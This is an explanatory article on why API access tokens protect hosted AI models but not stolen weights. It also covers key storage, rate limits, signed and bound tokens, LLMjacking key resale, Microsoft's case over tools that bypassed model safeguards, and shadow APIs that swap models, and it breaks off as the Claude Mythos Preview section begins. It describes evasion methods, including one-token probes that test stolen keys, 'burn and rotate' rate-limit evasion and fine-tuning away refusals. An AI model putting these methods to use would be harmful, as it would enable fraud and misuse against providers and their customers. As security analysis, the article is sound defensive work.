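# API access tokens for hosted AI models and why they do not stop stolen weights from being used

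## Hosted models, weights and access tokens

A hosted AI model runs on its provider's servers. Customers send it requests over the internet and get answers back, but they never receive the model itself. OpenAI released GPT-4 this way, as Anthropic did its Claude models. Each request includes an access token, a secret string which shows that the sender may use the service, and the servers reject requests that lack a valid one. This check controls access only to the provider's service. The model is a set of files, and anyone who obtains a copy of them can run the model on other machines without a token.

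### Weights, inference and two kinds of token

Nearly all of a language model's size comes from its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers learned in training and stored in files. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. They take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per number, or 405 gigabytes when compressed to one byte, as is common. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figures for the memory needed to load the model. Either version fits on an ordinary external drive. The research organisation RAND (2024) estimated that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes, and cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND treated the weights as the main thing to protect because they contain most of what that money bought.

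Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output. A language model takes in text and calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text. The surrounding software picks one piece, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

Engineers also use "token" for a unit of text, which has nothing to do with an access token. A text token is a word or part of a word, and RAND's rule of thumb is four text tokens to every three English words. Language models process and generate text in these units, and providers charge by them. In early 2025, according to Solaiman and colleagues, Anthropic charged $3 per million input text tokens and $15 per million output text tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A customer could buy all of these text tokens using a single access token.

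The customer's program reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), which defines the format of requests and replies. The most common kind of access token is the API key, a long string that the provider issues to a customer's account. The service checks the key to identify who is making the request (authentication) and, separately, to decide what that party may do (authorisation). The provider can revoke an access token, after which the service refuses it.

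### Three ways to give people a model

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the options for releasing a model on a scale of six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. The scale is still in use, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) compares its own proposal with it. For access tokens, the main distinction is whether the user has a copy of the weights.

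Users of a hosted model do not have its weights. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) explained the purpose of this arrangement by noting that a model is both information that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that does useful work on the right computer. A hosting company lets customers use the tool but keeps the information. The company can monitor how customers use the model, shut out those who break the rules, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful.

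A developer can instead let approved users download the weights. Llama's *Hugging Face* page, named after the site where many developers share models, explains how. The applicant fills in some details and accepts a licence, Meta reviews the application, which can take a few days, and an email then confirms access to the files. Hugging Face calls a model released this way a gated model. Downloading gated weights can also require an access token. Users of the Dell Enterprise Hub, a catalogue of models for companies, supply a Hugging Face token so that their machine can fetch the weights. This token controls access to the download, and users who already have the files don't need it to run them.

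Under open release, anyone may download what the developer has published without needing approval. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes fully open releases, which include every component, from those that withhold some components, often the training data. Users can download the weights in both cases.

I would not make much of the difference between the approved download and the open one once the files are out.

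Shevlane's reasons are that a developer cannot take back information it has shared and that recipients can easily pass it on. One approved user can leak the weights, as Meta found with LLaMA in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which hinders casual misusers. However, the report says motivated people can still get the files from wherever someone has stored or reposted them.

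### Why the token is not part of the model

The central argument fits in two lines. Let *w* be the weights, *x* an input, and *f*(*x*; *w*) the output that the model computes from them. Let *t* be an access token. A hosted service then computes a different function, *A*:

> *A*(*t*, *x*) = *f*(*x*; *w*), if *t* is valid and the request is permitted
>
> *A*(*t*, *x*) = refusal, otherwise

The token appears only in the condition, not in *f*. Anyone who has *w* and software that implements *f* can therefore compute *f*(*x*; *w*) for any *x*, including inputs the service would refuse from every customer.

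By RAND's account, getting software that carries out *f* does not take much work. RAND names only two prerequisites for abusing stolen weights: computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together. RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand text tokens. Buying the machines costs more. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running the compressed Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight specialised processors, worth about $200,000, though a user can also rent them by the hour. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights because it is much less information, more employees need to know it, and an attacker might infer it from the weights.

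Withholding the code for running a model also does little to stop people from using its weights. Developers sometimes publish this code while keeping the weights closed, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*. Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive output, released the weights of their chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but Shevlane reports that users could find substitutes online.

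When someone serves a downloaded model, the server software checks the access token. Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication* is a guide to running a small Llama model on one's own machine. In it, the operator makes up an API key and enters it when starting the server, which then rejects requests without that key. Meta, which trained the model, is not involved. Someone running stolen weights with the same software would likewise set their own keys.

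Ren, Wu and colleagues made this point early, in *Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away* (2021). They observed that checking a user's identity online leaves a threat because "the protection is separate from the model", and that such checks do not work when the model runs offline. They proposed a model lock, a change that makes a model perform badly unless the user supplies a secret key.

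Shipping an ordinary check together with the weights would not help. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes a "naive wrapper" that returns the model's output only if a digital signature verifies. A user who can read the whole program can delete the line that tests the signature and recover the original model. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a check must be so entangled with the model's own calculations that removing it would ruin the model. An attacker who steals weights from a hosted service has no check to remove, because the check runs on the provider's servers.

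*f* is only part of the hosted product. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists what a provider may add to the core model: hidden instructions placed before the user's text, filters, web search, knowledge bases and other tools. A thief who takes only the weights gets none of these, and the copy may do worse than the commercial service on tasks that depend on them. The copy also lacks the filters that block harmful requests. Some safeguards are part of the weights, because developers also train models to refuse, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious actors could remove these safeguards by further training.

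The argument assumes that the thief has *w* in usable form. A token check is no obstacle at that point, but the argument doesn't address how hard the weights are to get.

### Complete mediation

The underlying principle is complete mediation, one of eight rules for designing protection that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They pictured a wall around each object, with a guard at its door. The guard protects the object only if there is no other way in.

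The token check on a hosted model covers requests sent through the API, but not the other ways a person could read the weight files. For customers, who must use the API, the model resembles what Saltzer and Schroeder called a protected subsystem, a set of programs and data in which only those programs can touch the data directly and outsiders must call at fixed entry points. But the weights also sit on storage systems and on the machines that perform inference, and some insiders (employees, contractors or partners with legitimate access to the organisation's systems) can reach those machines without sending the API a request.

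An access token can fail to protect even a hosted model. The *Security* documentation for vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, warns operators not to rely on its API key alone, because the key covers only some of the addresses at which the server accepts requests. Others give access to the same model without a key. The standard fix is to put another program in front of the server that lets through only requests to the addresses meant for customers. This fix can't protect a copy of the weights on somebody else's computer, because requests to that copy don't pass through the operator's server.

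Saltzer and Schroeder also saw this problem. They used the phrase "putting strings on information" for controlling what a recipient does with information after getting it, and gave the example of a tax adviser who should not pass a client's income figures to a mailing-list firm. In 1975, few computer systems could do this, and their mechanisms were incomplete. Model locks are one attempt to control weights in this way. Another is to encrypt the weights and have a remote party release the decryption key only after checking the processor's attestation, a signed statement about the software it is running.

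### Three things a thief can take

People use "stealing a model" to mean at least three different losses: unauthorised use, copying a model through queries, and weight theft, which means obtaining a copy of the weights without permission. Ren and colleagues list the first two separately.

Someone who steals a customer's API key can use the model on the provider's servers, usually at that customer's expense. Access tokens are meant to prevent this unauthorized use. A token check cannot distinguish a thief from the rightful holder of the same key, but the provider can revoke the key once anyone notices the theft. The thief then keeps only the answers the model has already given.

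A thief can also copy a model's abilities by collecting many of its answers and training another model to imitate them. Engineers call this distillation, and it is also a routine, legitimate way to make a cheaper model from an expensive one. Solaiman and colleagues mention distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1 small enough for a personal computer. Model extraction is narrower and means working out the original's actual weights, or its internal dimensions, from its answers. A token check helps only partly against either. It ties queries to an account, so the provider can limit queries or cut the account off, but a paying customer with a valid token passes every check, and revoking the token does not undo what the second model has already learned.

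A token check cannot stop anyone from using weights that have already been stolen. The thief's machine computes *f*(*x*; *w*) without contacting the provider, so the provider has no request to refuse, and revoking every access token would not interrupt the computation. In Shevlane's terms, a token check is a "use control". He argued that developers also need controls on modification and reproduction, including strong defences against theft from their own servers.

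## How a token check works, from request to reply

Suppose a company wants its customer-service program to call Claude. The program needs an API key, and every request it sends goes through several checks before any model runs.

### Making the key and storing its hash

An administrator at the company creates the key on Anthropic's website, names it and chooses when it will expire. Anthropic's *Authentication* lists preset lifetimes from three hours to 30 days, and the administrator can also choose a custom period or no expiry. The administrator links the key to an employee or to a service account (an account for a program), and the key stops working when the company removes that employee or retires that account. Anthropic still accepts an older type of key that isn't linked to an employee or service account, and this type can keep working after the person who made it leaves.

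OpenAI shows a full key only when the customer creates it, and tells customers who lose one to make another. A service that follows this rule needs to store only a hash of the key. A hash function turns a string of any length into a short string of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the output to the input. When a key *k* arrives, the service computes *H*(*k*) and looks it up in its list of stored hashes. A match identifies the key's owner. Someone who steals the list can't use its entries as keys, because the service would hash each entry again and find no match.

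The World Food Programme's *API key hashing* describes this design, using the standard hash function SHA-256. The engineers considered bcrypt and Argon2, which are deliberately slow, but wanted something simple to generate and fast to check. Slow functions help protect passwords because people pick ones that attackers can guess. A random 128-bit key, by contrast, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and an attacker testing a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

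LLM Gateway, a vendor of gateway software, mixes a secret into each hash so that a thief who has only the database can't test guesses. The company points out that a service whose dashboard can show last month's key again must have stored it in readable form. But a service that shows each key only once could still store it that way, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explains in its guide to keys how it stores them.

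### From the customer's program to the model and back

The program sends its request over HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's protocol. The key follows the word "Bearer" in a header, a labelled line before the main content. The main content names a model, supplies the text and sets a maximum length for the reply. Encryption hides all of this from anyone watching the network, but it does not protect a key that the customer has exposed elsewhere. Anthropic advises against putting a key in a web page's code, where any visitor can read it. The page should instead send the visitor's question to the customer's own server, which holds the key and calls Claude. A program that calls Claude directly from a browser has to send a header with "dangerous" in its name.

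The request first reaches the provider's gateway, a server that decides whether to let it through. The gateway hashes the key and finds the matching record. If the key has expired, Anthropic returns error 401, an authentication error. Otherwise the gateway reads from the record which account to bill and what the key may do. OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions* lists three permission levels: All (the default), Restricted and Read Only. Anthropic lets customers restrict a key to one workspace (a division of the account with its own limits) and to approved internet addresses. The gateway also checks that the account may use the requested model and has enough allowance left.

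If the checks pass, the gateway sends the request to an inference server, one of the machines that hold the weights. In a typical design, the gateway presents its own internal credential instead of the customer's key, and the inference server accepts requests only from programs that have such a credential.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish little about this stage, but other companies document the same swap in products for AI agents, programs in which a model takes actions. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime handles model authentication at the gateway* describes a router that removes any credentials the agent supplied and inserts the real key before forwarding the request. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's version with 16 probes. An authenticated request to GitHub succeeded, but the program that made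 it could not find the credential in its environment, the usual file locations or the headers it had prepared. The team calls this a functional evaluation, not a certification, which seems right for a small test of one product.

The swap keeps customers' keys off the machines that hold the weights. It also means the inference server can't check customers itself and has to trust the gateway. Anyone who obtains the internal credential skips every check described so far.

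Once the inference server has computed the answer, the gateway counts the text tokens, charges the account, logs the request and returns the reply. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, the reply's headers include a unique ID for the request and the account's remaining allowance. Customers can also add their own ID to a request. OpenAI logs this ID so that support staff can later check whether a request that timed out arrived.

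### A rate limit with numbers

Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a monthly spending cap, which rises from $500 to $200,000 over the three standard tiers, and per-minute limits on requests, input text tokens and output text tokens.

Anthropic enforces the rates with a token bucket. Here "token" has a third meaning, a unit of allowance. The bucket holds at most *B* units and refills at *r* units a second. A request that costs *c* units goes through if the bucket holds at least *c*, and the gateway then removes *c*. If the bucket holds *b* units now, then after *s* seconds without requests it holds:

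> min(*B*, *b* + *rs*)

Under the lowest standard limit, a customer may send Claude Fable 5.2 up to 500,000 input text tokens a minute, so *r* is about 8,333 a second. In this example, *B* is one minute's allowance, and the customer sends five requests at once, each containing 120,000 text tokens of documents.

| Time | Event | Allowance left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The bucket is full | 500,000 |
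| 0 s | The gateway accepts four requests | 20,000 |
| 0 s | The gateway refuses the fifth | 20,000 |
| 12 s | The bucket has regained 100,000 | 120,000 |
| 12 s | The customer resends the fifth request and the gateway accepts it | 0 |

A refused request gets error 429, which can include the number of seconds to wait. The bucket lets through at most about 517,000 text tokens in two seconds. A simpler scheme that restored the whole allowance at the start of each minute would let a customer send 500,000 in the last second of one minute and another 500,000 in the first second of the next.

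Anthropic doesn't count cached text, which is text stored from an earlier request. If 100,000 of the 120,000 text tokens in each request came from the cache, only the other 20,000 would count, and a full bucket would cover 25 requests instead of four.

The monthly spending cap can stop a customer before the rate limit does. At $3 per million input text tokens, the early-2025 price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a customer sending 500,000 a minute would use up $500 in about five and a half hours. Anthropic also limits how fast a customer's usage can grow, which could stop the burst in the table even with a full bucket. The standard limits apply to the whole organisation, so creating more keys doesn't raise them. The limits also slow down anyone trying to copy a model through its answers.

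### Opaque keys and signed tokens

The key in this example is opaque, a random string that means nothing without the provider's record of it. A signed token carries the information itself. The common format, the JSON Web Token (JWT), has three parts: a header that names the signing method, a payload that lists facts such as the issuer and the expiry time, and a signature that covers both. Anyone who holds a standard signed JWT can read the payload, but changing it makes the signature invalid. A server with the right verification key can check the signature and the expiry time without looking up a record of the token.

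Providers now use signed tokens to replace keys that could otherwise sit in a company's systems for years. Anthropic made this method, called workload identity federation, generally available in June 2026 (*Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*). OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* gives the example of a program running on GitHub. GitHub issues the program a signed token that names its code repository, and the program sends the token to OpenAI. As OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* explains, OpenAI checks the token's issuer, intended recipient, expiry time and signature, then compares the repository with a rule that the customer wrote. If the token passes these checks and matches the rule, OpenAI issues an access token that is valid for at most an hour. The rule can restrict the service account's permissions but can't expand them.

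Opaque keys can be cancelled faster than signed tokens. OpenAI can revoke an API key within a few seconds, but a signed token works until it expires if the server checks only the signature and the date. According to Anthropic's *Archive Federation Rule*, when a customer archives a federation rule, Anthropic immediately stops issuing tokens under it, but tokens already issued remain valid until they expire. Microsoft's *Configurable token lifetimes* gives the same warning about access tokens in Microsoft's identity service and describes the choice of lifetime as a trade-off with performance.

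A thief can use a stolen opaque key until a few seconds after someone notices the theft, and a stolen signed token until it expires at the latest. If the company notices within ten minutes, the opaque key is safer than a signed token with an hour left. If the theft happens at 9 p.m. on Friday and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, the thief can use the opaque key for 60 hours, but the signed token for one hour at most. Short-lived signed tokens therefore seem the better choice for most companies, because thefts that go unnoticed for a long time do the most damage.

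An opaque key can also be short-lived, but someone has to keep replacing it, whereas software can renew a federated token automatically. Short-term keys for Claude on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, fall in between, lasting 12 hours by default. Short lifetimes don't help if the thief can obtain fresh tokens. Anthropic warns that a long-lived secret one step earlier, such as a cloud credential that can create identity tokens, can undermine this protection.

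A provider could also keep a list of cancelled tokens and check each request against it. This brings back the lookup that the signature was supposed to avoid, but the extra work seems small for a hosted model. The gateway already has to look up the account's remaining allowance, and OpenAI also applies its usual project and address checks to short-lived tokens. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft guide for US federal agencies, sets a baseline token lifetime and lets it vary with whether the service can revoke tokens and detect compromise.

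### Tying a token to its owner

API keys and most signed tokens are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use without proving they hold a cryptographic key. The client sends the whole secret with every request, so a copy sent from a thief's laptop works as well as the original. A list of approved IP addresses can block the laptop, but not a thief working from inside the customer's network.

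*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes how to tie a token to one client. The client generates a private key, which it never sends, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. When the client asks for an access token, the server ties the token to the public key, for instance by writing a fingerprint of the key into the token. For every later request, the client signs a new proof with its private key. The proof contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique ID and a hash of the access token. The server checks that the signature matches the public key tied to the token, that the details match the request and that the proof is recent.

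A thief who copies only the token can't produce a proof. If the thief also copies a proof, they can try to replay it, but the server can refuse a proof that is too old or whose ID it has already seen.

The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, which matters more for language models than for many other services. Ordinary prompts to Claude all go to the same address by the same method, so under DPoP a captured proof would work with any prompt until it was too old to be accepted or the server recognised its ID. DPoP relies on HTTPS to prevent the capture. It doesn't protect against malicious code inside the client, which can sign proofs with the client's private key. Fett and colleagues leave that threat out of scope.

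OpenAI doesn't use DPoP for its short-lived tokens. OpenAI's *Mutual TLS* describes an alternative, in which the client must prove during the encrypted connection that it holds the private key for an approved certificate. xAI's *mTLS Authentication* describes the same kind of check for enterprise customers. With this check, a stolen API key isn't enough to gain access. But OpenAI verifies the access token and the certificate independently, so a thief could pair a stolen token with any certificate that the customer's settings accept, including one taken from a different program. OpenAI also doesn't check lists of revoked certificates, so if a certificate is stolen, the customer has to change which certificates it accepts.

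### Dynaseal: limits signed into the token

Phone apps are harder to protect because the company that makes the app doesn't control the phone. Anyone who takes the app apart can extract a key stored inside it. The company can keep the key on its own server instead, but that server then has to relay all the traffic between the phone and the model provider. *Dynaseal* (Zhao, Nan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the server issue a signed token for each call, so that the phone can contact the provider directly.

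The company gets an ID and a secret signing key from the provider. When the phone app needs the model, it asks the company's server for a token. The server creates a JWT containing the company's ID, the permitted model, the maximum number of text tokens and an expiry time about one second away, then signs it and sends it to the app. The app sends the JWT to the provider with its prompt. The provider verifies the signature, enforces the limits, replies to the app and then notifies the company's server of the response. If a user edits the token to get a bigger model or a longer answer, the signature becomes invalid.

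Zhao and colleagues reported that the company's server carries no traffic with a key stored in the app, double the traffic with a relay, and "minimal" traffic with Dynaseal. In the abstract of a workshop version, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) reported that Dynaseal cut this traffic by up to 99% compared with a relay and added no latency for the phone.

Both results look too favorable. The phone has to fetch a token before it can call the model, which takes time, so the zero probably refers only to the model call. If the notification contains the full response, the company's server still receives every answer once, whereas a relay would receive it and also send it on. A 99% saving would then not be possible for long answers.

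A slow connection could also use up the token's one-second lifetime before the request arrives, and anyone who copies the token can use it until it expires. The design works only if the provider enforces the new fields. Anthropic now takes a different approach for iPhone and Mac apps. Apple's App Attest service certifies that the app is genuine and unmodified, and Anthropic gives the device an access token that lasts an hour and works only for calls to its main model interface.

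### The case for structured access

Nobody knows at release everything people will do with a model. The best argument for structured access, the hosted arrangement Shevlane described, is that a provider that runs the model can change the terms later, while a developer that publishes weights has to get the decision right the first time. Anthropic, for example, may start new customers on reduced limits, partly to prevent fraud and abuse, and raises the limits as they build up a history. If a new kind of misuse appears, a provider can tighten a limit, block a type of request, retrain the model or close an account.

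Customers have to send their text to the provider, and they can lose access mid-month if they reach a spending cap. OpenAI warns that a model's behaviour may change between versions, and advises customers to keep to one version and run their own tests. For a model that could do serious harm, these drawbacks for customers seem worth accepting.

All of the provider's powers depend on requests reaching its servers. To meter use, the gateway subtracts each request from a balance in the provider's records. A copy of the weights on another machine has no such balance, so its user can run it as fast as the hardware allows. To monitor use, the provider must log each request or at least inspect it as it passes through. OpenAI's support staff can find out whether a customer's request arrived, but they have no record of a prompt typed into a copy elsewhere.

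To update a hosted model, the provider replaces the weights *w* on its servers with new weights *w*′, and later requests get *f*(*x*; *w*′). Anyone with a copy of the old weights still gets *f*(*x*; *w*), along with any flaw the provider meant to fix. Refusing a request or revoking a token takes effect at the gateway, and requests to a copy running elsewhere never pass through it.

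## Unauthorised use without theft of the weights: resold keys and Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders can use a hosted model without a copy of its weights by sending the provider requests with someone else's access token. Criminals sell this kind of access cheaply, while other companies pay for it. In April 2026, a small group also reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release because of its skill at breaking into software. Nobody has reported that the weights left the provider in either case.

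### How thieves get access

The security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking for the use of stolen access to large language models (LLMs). Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* described a tenfold increase in requests during July 2024. The trade has since become more organised. On 2 November 2026, Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, published *The Rise of LLMJacking*, which draws on break-ins that Mandiant had investigated. The victims were financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. Some incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and at some the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access.

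Thieves get API keys through phishing, leaked source code, badly configured systems and code that runs on users' devices, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). But the most common way in was a stolen or exposed cloud credential, such as a service account key or a session token (which shows that a user has already logged in).

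A stolen cloud credential with broad permissions can be more useful to a thief than an API key, because it lets the thief switch on AI services and create new keys as well as call models. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that several victims had never activated the AI services that appeared on their bills. Such a company has no AI key to protect, and revoking the thief's key does little good while the thief can create another.

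One group, which Google calls UNC6993, got in through a misconfigured service account key. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* recounts that the group then tried to create more keys and enable more services, and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges. The group also ran a fake application page that persuaded people to visit the real AI service and paste back a block of data containing their active access token. The service had issued that token after checking the user's password and second factor, so the thieves didn't have to pass either check, which is the usual weakness of bearer tokens.

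Before using a stolen key heavily, thieves check that it works by sending a request that limits the reply to one text token. This costs almost nothing and causes no jump in the victim's usage. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов*, lists these requests among the signs that Google advises companies to watch for.

Rate limits slow a thief down, but one attacker got around them by continually creating and deleting service accounts, a method Google calls "burn and rotate". The attacker also watched the victim's billing page to track the damage. This method presumably works only where limits apply to each service account separately, whereas Anthropic's standard limits apply to the whole organisation.

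### Jet Night and the pooling of stolen keys

Criminals who steal access often leave the selling to others. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google found this division of labour and calls the resale services "LLM Mixers". A mixer collects stolen keys and puts its own gateway in front of them. Subscribers pay the mixer, which meters their use and relays their requests to the real provider.

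The mixer therefore runs a second token check. Let *u* be the access token that the mixer issues to a subscriber, and let *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ be the stolen keys in its pool. With *A* as the provider's own check, the mixer computes:

> *R*(*u*, *x*) = *A*(*t*ᵢ, *x*), if *u* belongs to a paying subscriber and some *t*ᵢ in the pool still works

The provider receives only *t*ᵢ and the request. It bills the key's owner and records the subscriber's prompts under that owner's account. If the provider revokes *t*ᵢ, the mixer can use another key, and the subscriber may not notice.

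*LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes one of these services, Jet Night, which offers an "unlimited" plan for about $60 a month and which Google believes runs on stolen keys. At the early-2025 price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $60 would buy four million output text tokens. A reseller paying full price would lose money on any subscriber who used more than that. Google found that Jet Night had shifted almost $1 million in model costs to one victim, about the revenue from 16,000 monthly subscriptions.

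One attacker made over half a million calls within eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second. Heaton (2026), in *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key*, connects these calls to Jet Night. Antipov likewise describes them together with the bill of nearly $1 million, but Sugue presents the calls and the bill as separate cases.

If both figures describe one victim, the million dollars probably built up over more than those eight hours. A million dollars over 500,000 calls is $2 a call, enough at the Sonnet price for 400,000 input tokens and 53,000 output tokens. Few ordinary chats are that long, although a coding agent working through a large set of files could come close, and a more expensive model would reach $2 with less text. Google put the worst single days at "exceeding $100,000" and gave $1 million as a cumulative total.

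Revoking a stolen key stops the charges on it, but at $100,000 a day, a theft that nobody notices for a 60-hour weekend costs $250,000. A spending cap limits the loss even if nobody notices. Sugue lists caps among Google's recommendations, along with per-model quotas and keys restricted to particular models and uses. However, a cap only works if the thief can't raise it. One attacker signed victims up to pay-as-you-go agreements for premium models, and someone with that much control over an account might also be able to raise its cap.

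Revocation also hurts the reseller. Jet Night has admitted on its public channel to outages, and Google thinks they happen when victims revoke their keys, according to Heaton. But a mixer can replace revoked keys. Suppose it acquires 20 keys a day and each lasts three days on average before its owner revokes it. The pool then settles at about 60 working keys. If owners revoked keys after one day on average, the pool would shrink to about 20, which might still be enough to serve most subscribers. To empty the pool, companies would have to stop losing keys.

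Revoking the AI key doesn't recover the computing time the thief used or the answers the thief's customers received. The intruder may also still be inside the victim's systems, with access that revoking the AI key would not remove. Antipov describes attackers who created hidden accounts and added their own login keys so that they could return, and The Hacker News reports that some copied database passwords and other companies' API keys from victims' secret stores.

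John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, also worries about what buyers do with cheap access, and warned of "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". There is some evidence for this. One attacker in Google's investigation installed a hidden program that used a language model to turn instructions into commands, then ran them on the machine. If a program like this lost its key, it would stop working only until the attacker supplied a new one.

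### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In December 2024 Microsoft sued the resellers, ten unidentified people, in a federal court in Virginia over the abuse of AI services, including the one through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. In 2025 it amended the complaint to name four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* sets out Microsoft's allegations against the network, which the company calls Storm-2139.

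According to Microsoft, members collected customers' credentials exposed on public websites and used them to get into those customers' AI accounts. Some members wrote tools to bypass the services' safeguards. Others adapted the tools and supplied them to users, often at several price levels. The users then generated forbidden material, much of it sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

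These users got around safeguards on a model that Microsoft was hosting, so keeping a model's weights private doesn't guarantee that it will refuse harmful requests. Microsoft could still change the safeguards or close the accounts.

The court issued an injunction that let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. The seizure cut off the service that sold access, which revoking keys one at a time could not do. After the court papers became public in January 2025, members speculated about who the defendants were and blamed one another, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft took this as evidence of "a powerful deterrent impact among its members".

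The arguing after the seizure seems to be better evidence that Microsoft's case disrupted people than that it deterred them. People who have just lost their website and fear a lawsuit will naturally argue, and some may still start again under another name. The case may have discouraged some sellers, but nearly two years later Google found a resale market that it expected to keep growing. Seizing the website and changing keys also could not remove images that users had already saved.

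### What buyers of proxy access receive

Not every cheap reseller uses stolen keys. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, but developers there can buy access through proxy servers, which send their requests from accounts registered elsewhere. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises research on this market by the think tank ChinaTalk. Some sellers reportedly charge as little as a tenth of the usual price for Claude.

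Sellers keep prices down through methods that range from breaking a provider's terms to fraud. Some collect free trial credits, resell other customers' unused allowances or split one subscription among several people. Others open accounts with stolen credit cards. Sellers can also make money from logs of customers' prompts and the model's answers, which are useful for training another model to imitate it. ChinaTalk relied mostly on interviews and circumstantial evidence, so the prices and methods it reports are a better guide to what sellers do than to how often they do it.

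Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, measured what buyers get from "shadow APIs", which they defined as services that resell restricted models without documenting where their access comes from. Starting from the published code of papers at two large AI conferences, they found 17 such services in use across 187 research papers. Individuals who gave no clear identity ran 15 of the 17. Four services had closed by the time the team finished writing.

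The team bought access to eight models from each of three popular sellers and sent the same test questions to the sellers and to the official services. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. The gap was smaller on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, where the best of the three sellers averaged 2.64 percentage points below the official services.

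Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap to see which model was really answering. The program sends carefully chosen prompts and compares the replies with those of known models. The table gives the closest match for each model sold.

| Model sold | Seller A | Seller E | Seller H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Same | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Same |
| GPT-5-mini | Same | Same | GPT-5 |
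| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same | Same | Same |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same | Same | Same |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Same | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Same | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven of the 24 (45.83%) failed to match. In the clearest cases of cheating, a customer paid for GPT-5 and got replies that looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download and run. Customers may not detect a substitution with a quick test. Seller H apparently replaced GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-7B, which scored within two percentage points of GPT-4o-mini on the science questions and fell well behind only on the mathematics.

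The 45.83% figure may overstate how common the fraud is. In four of the 11 mismatches, the closest match was a larger or newer relative of the model the customer had ordered. A seller trying to save money would have little reason to make that swap, and may just have sent requests for an old model to whichever version it had. LLMmap also makes errors, but when the team tested it on six services whose models they knew, it was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged an honest service in only 3% of trials. At that rate, it would produce less than one false alarm in 24 tests.

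The most striking result is that Gemini 2.5 Flash's medical score fell by more than half. Substitution doesn't explain the drop, because LLMmap identified the model correctly at all three sellers. Each seller's answers also agreed with the official ones on nearly the same share of questions, between 49.57% and 49.65%. This suggests a shared cause, perhaps a common supplier or a setting that reduced the model's reasoning, but Zhang and colleagues say they can't determine the cause from test scores. They also caution against extending the results to the other 14 services.

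A provider that finds a proxy account can close it, and the seller's customers then lose access until the seller opens another. Closing the account doesn't correct medical answers or research results that customers got from the wrong model, or erase logs that the seller has kept or sold, including any used for distillation.

### The reported access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In testing, the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had written working attacks that used them. Anthropic decided not to release the model generally and instead gave access, through Project Glasswing, to launch partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

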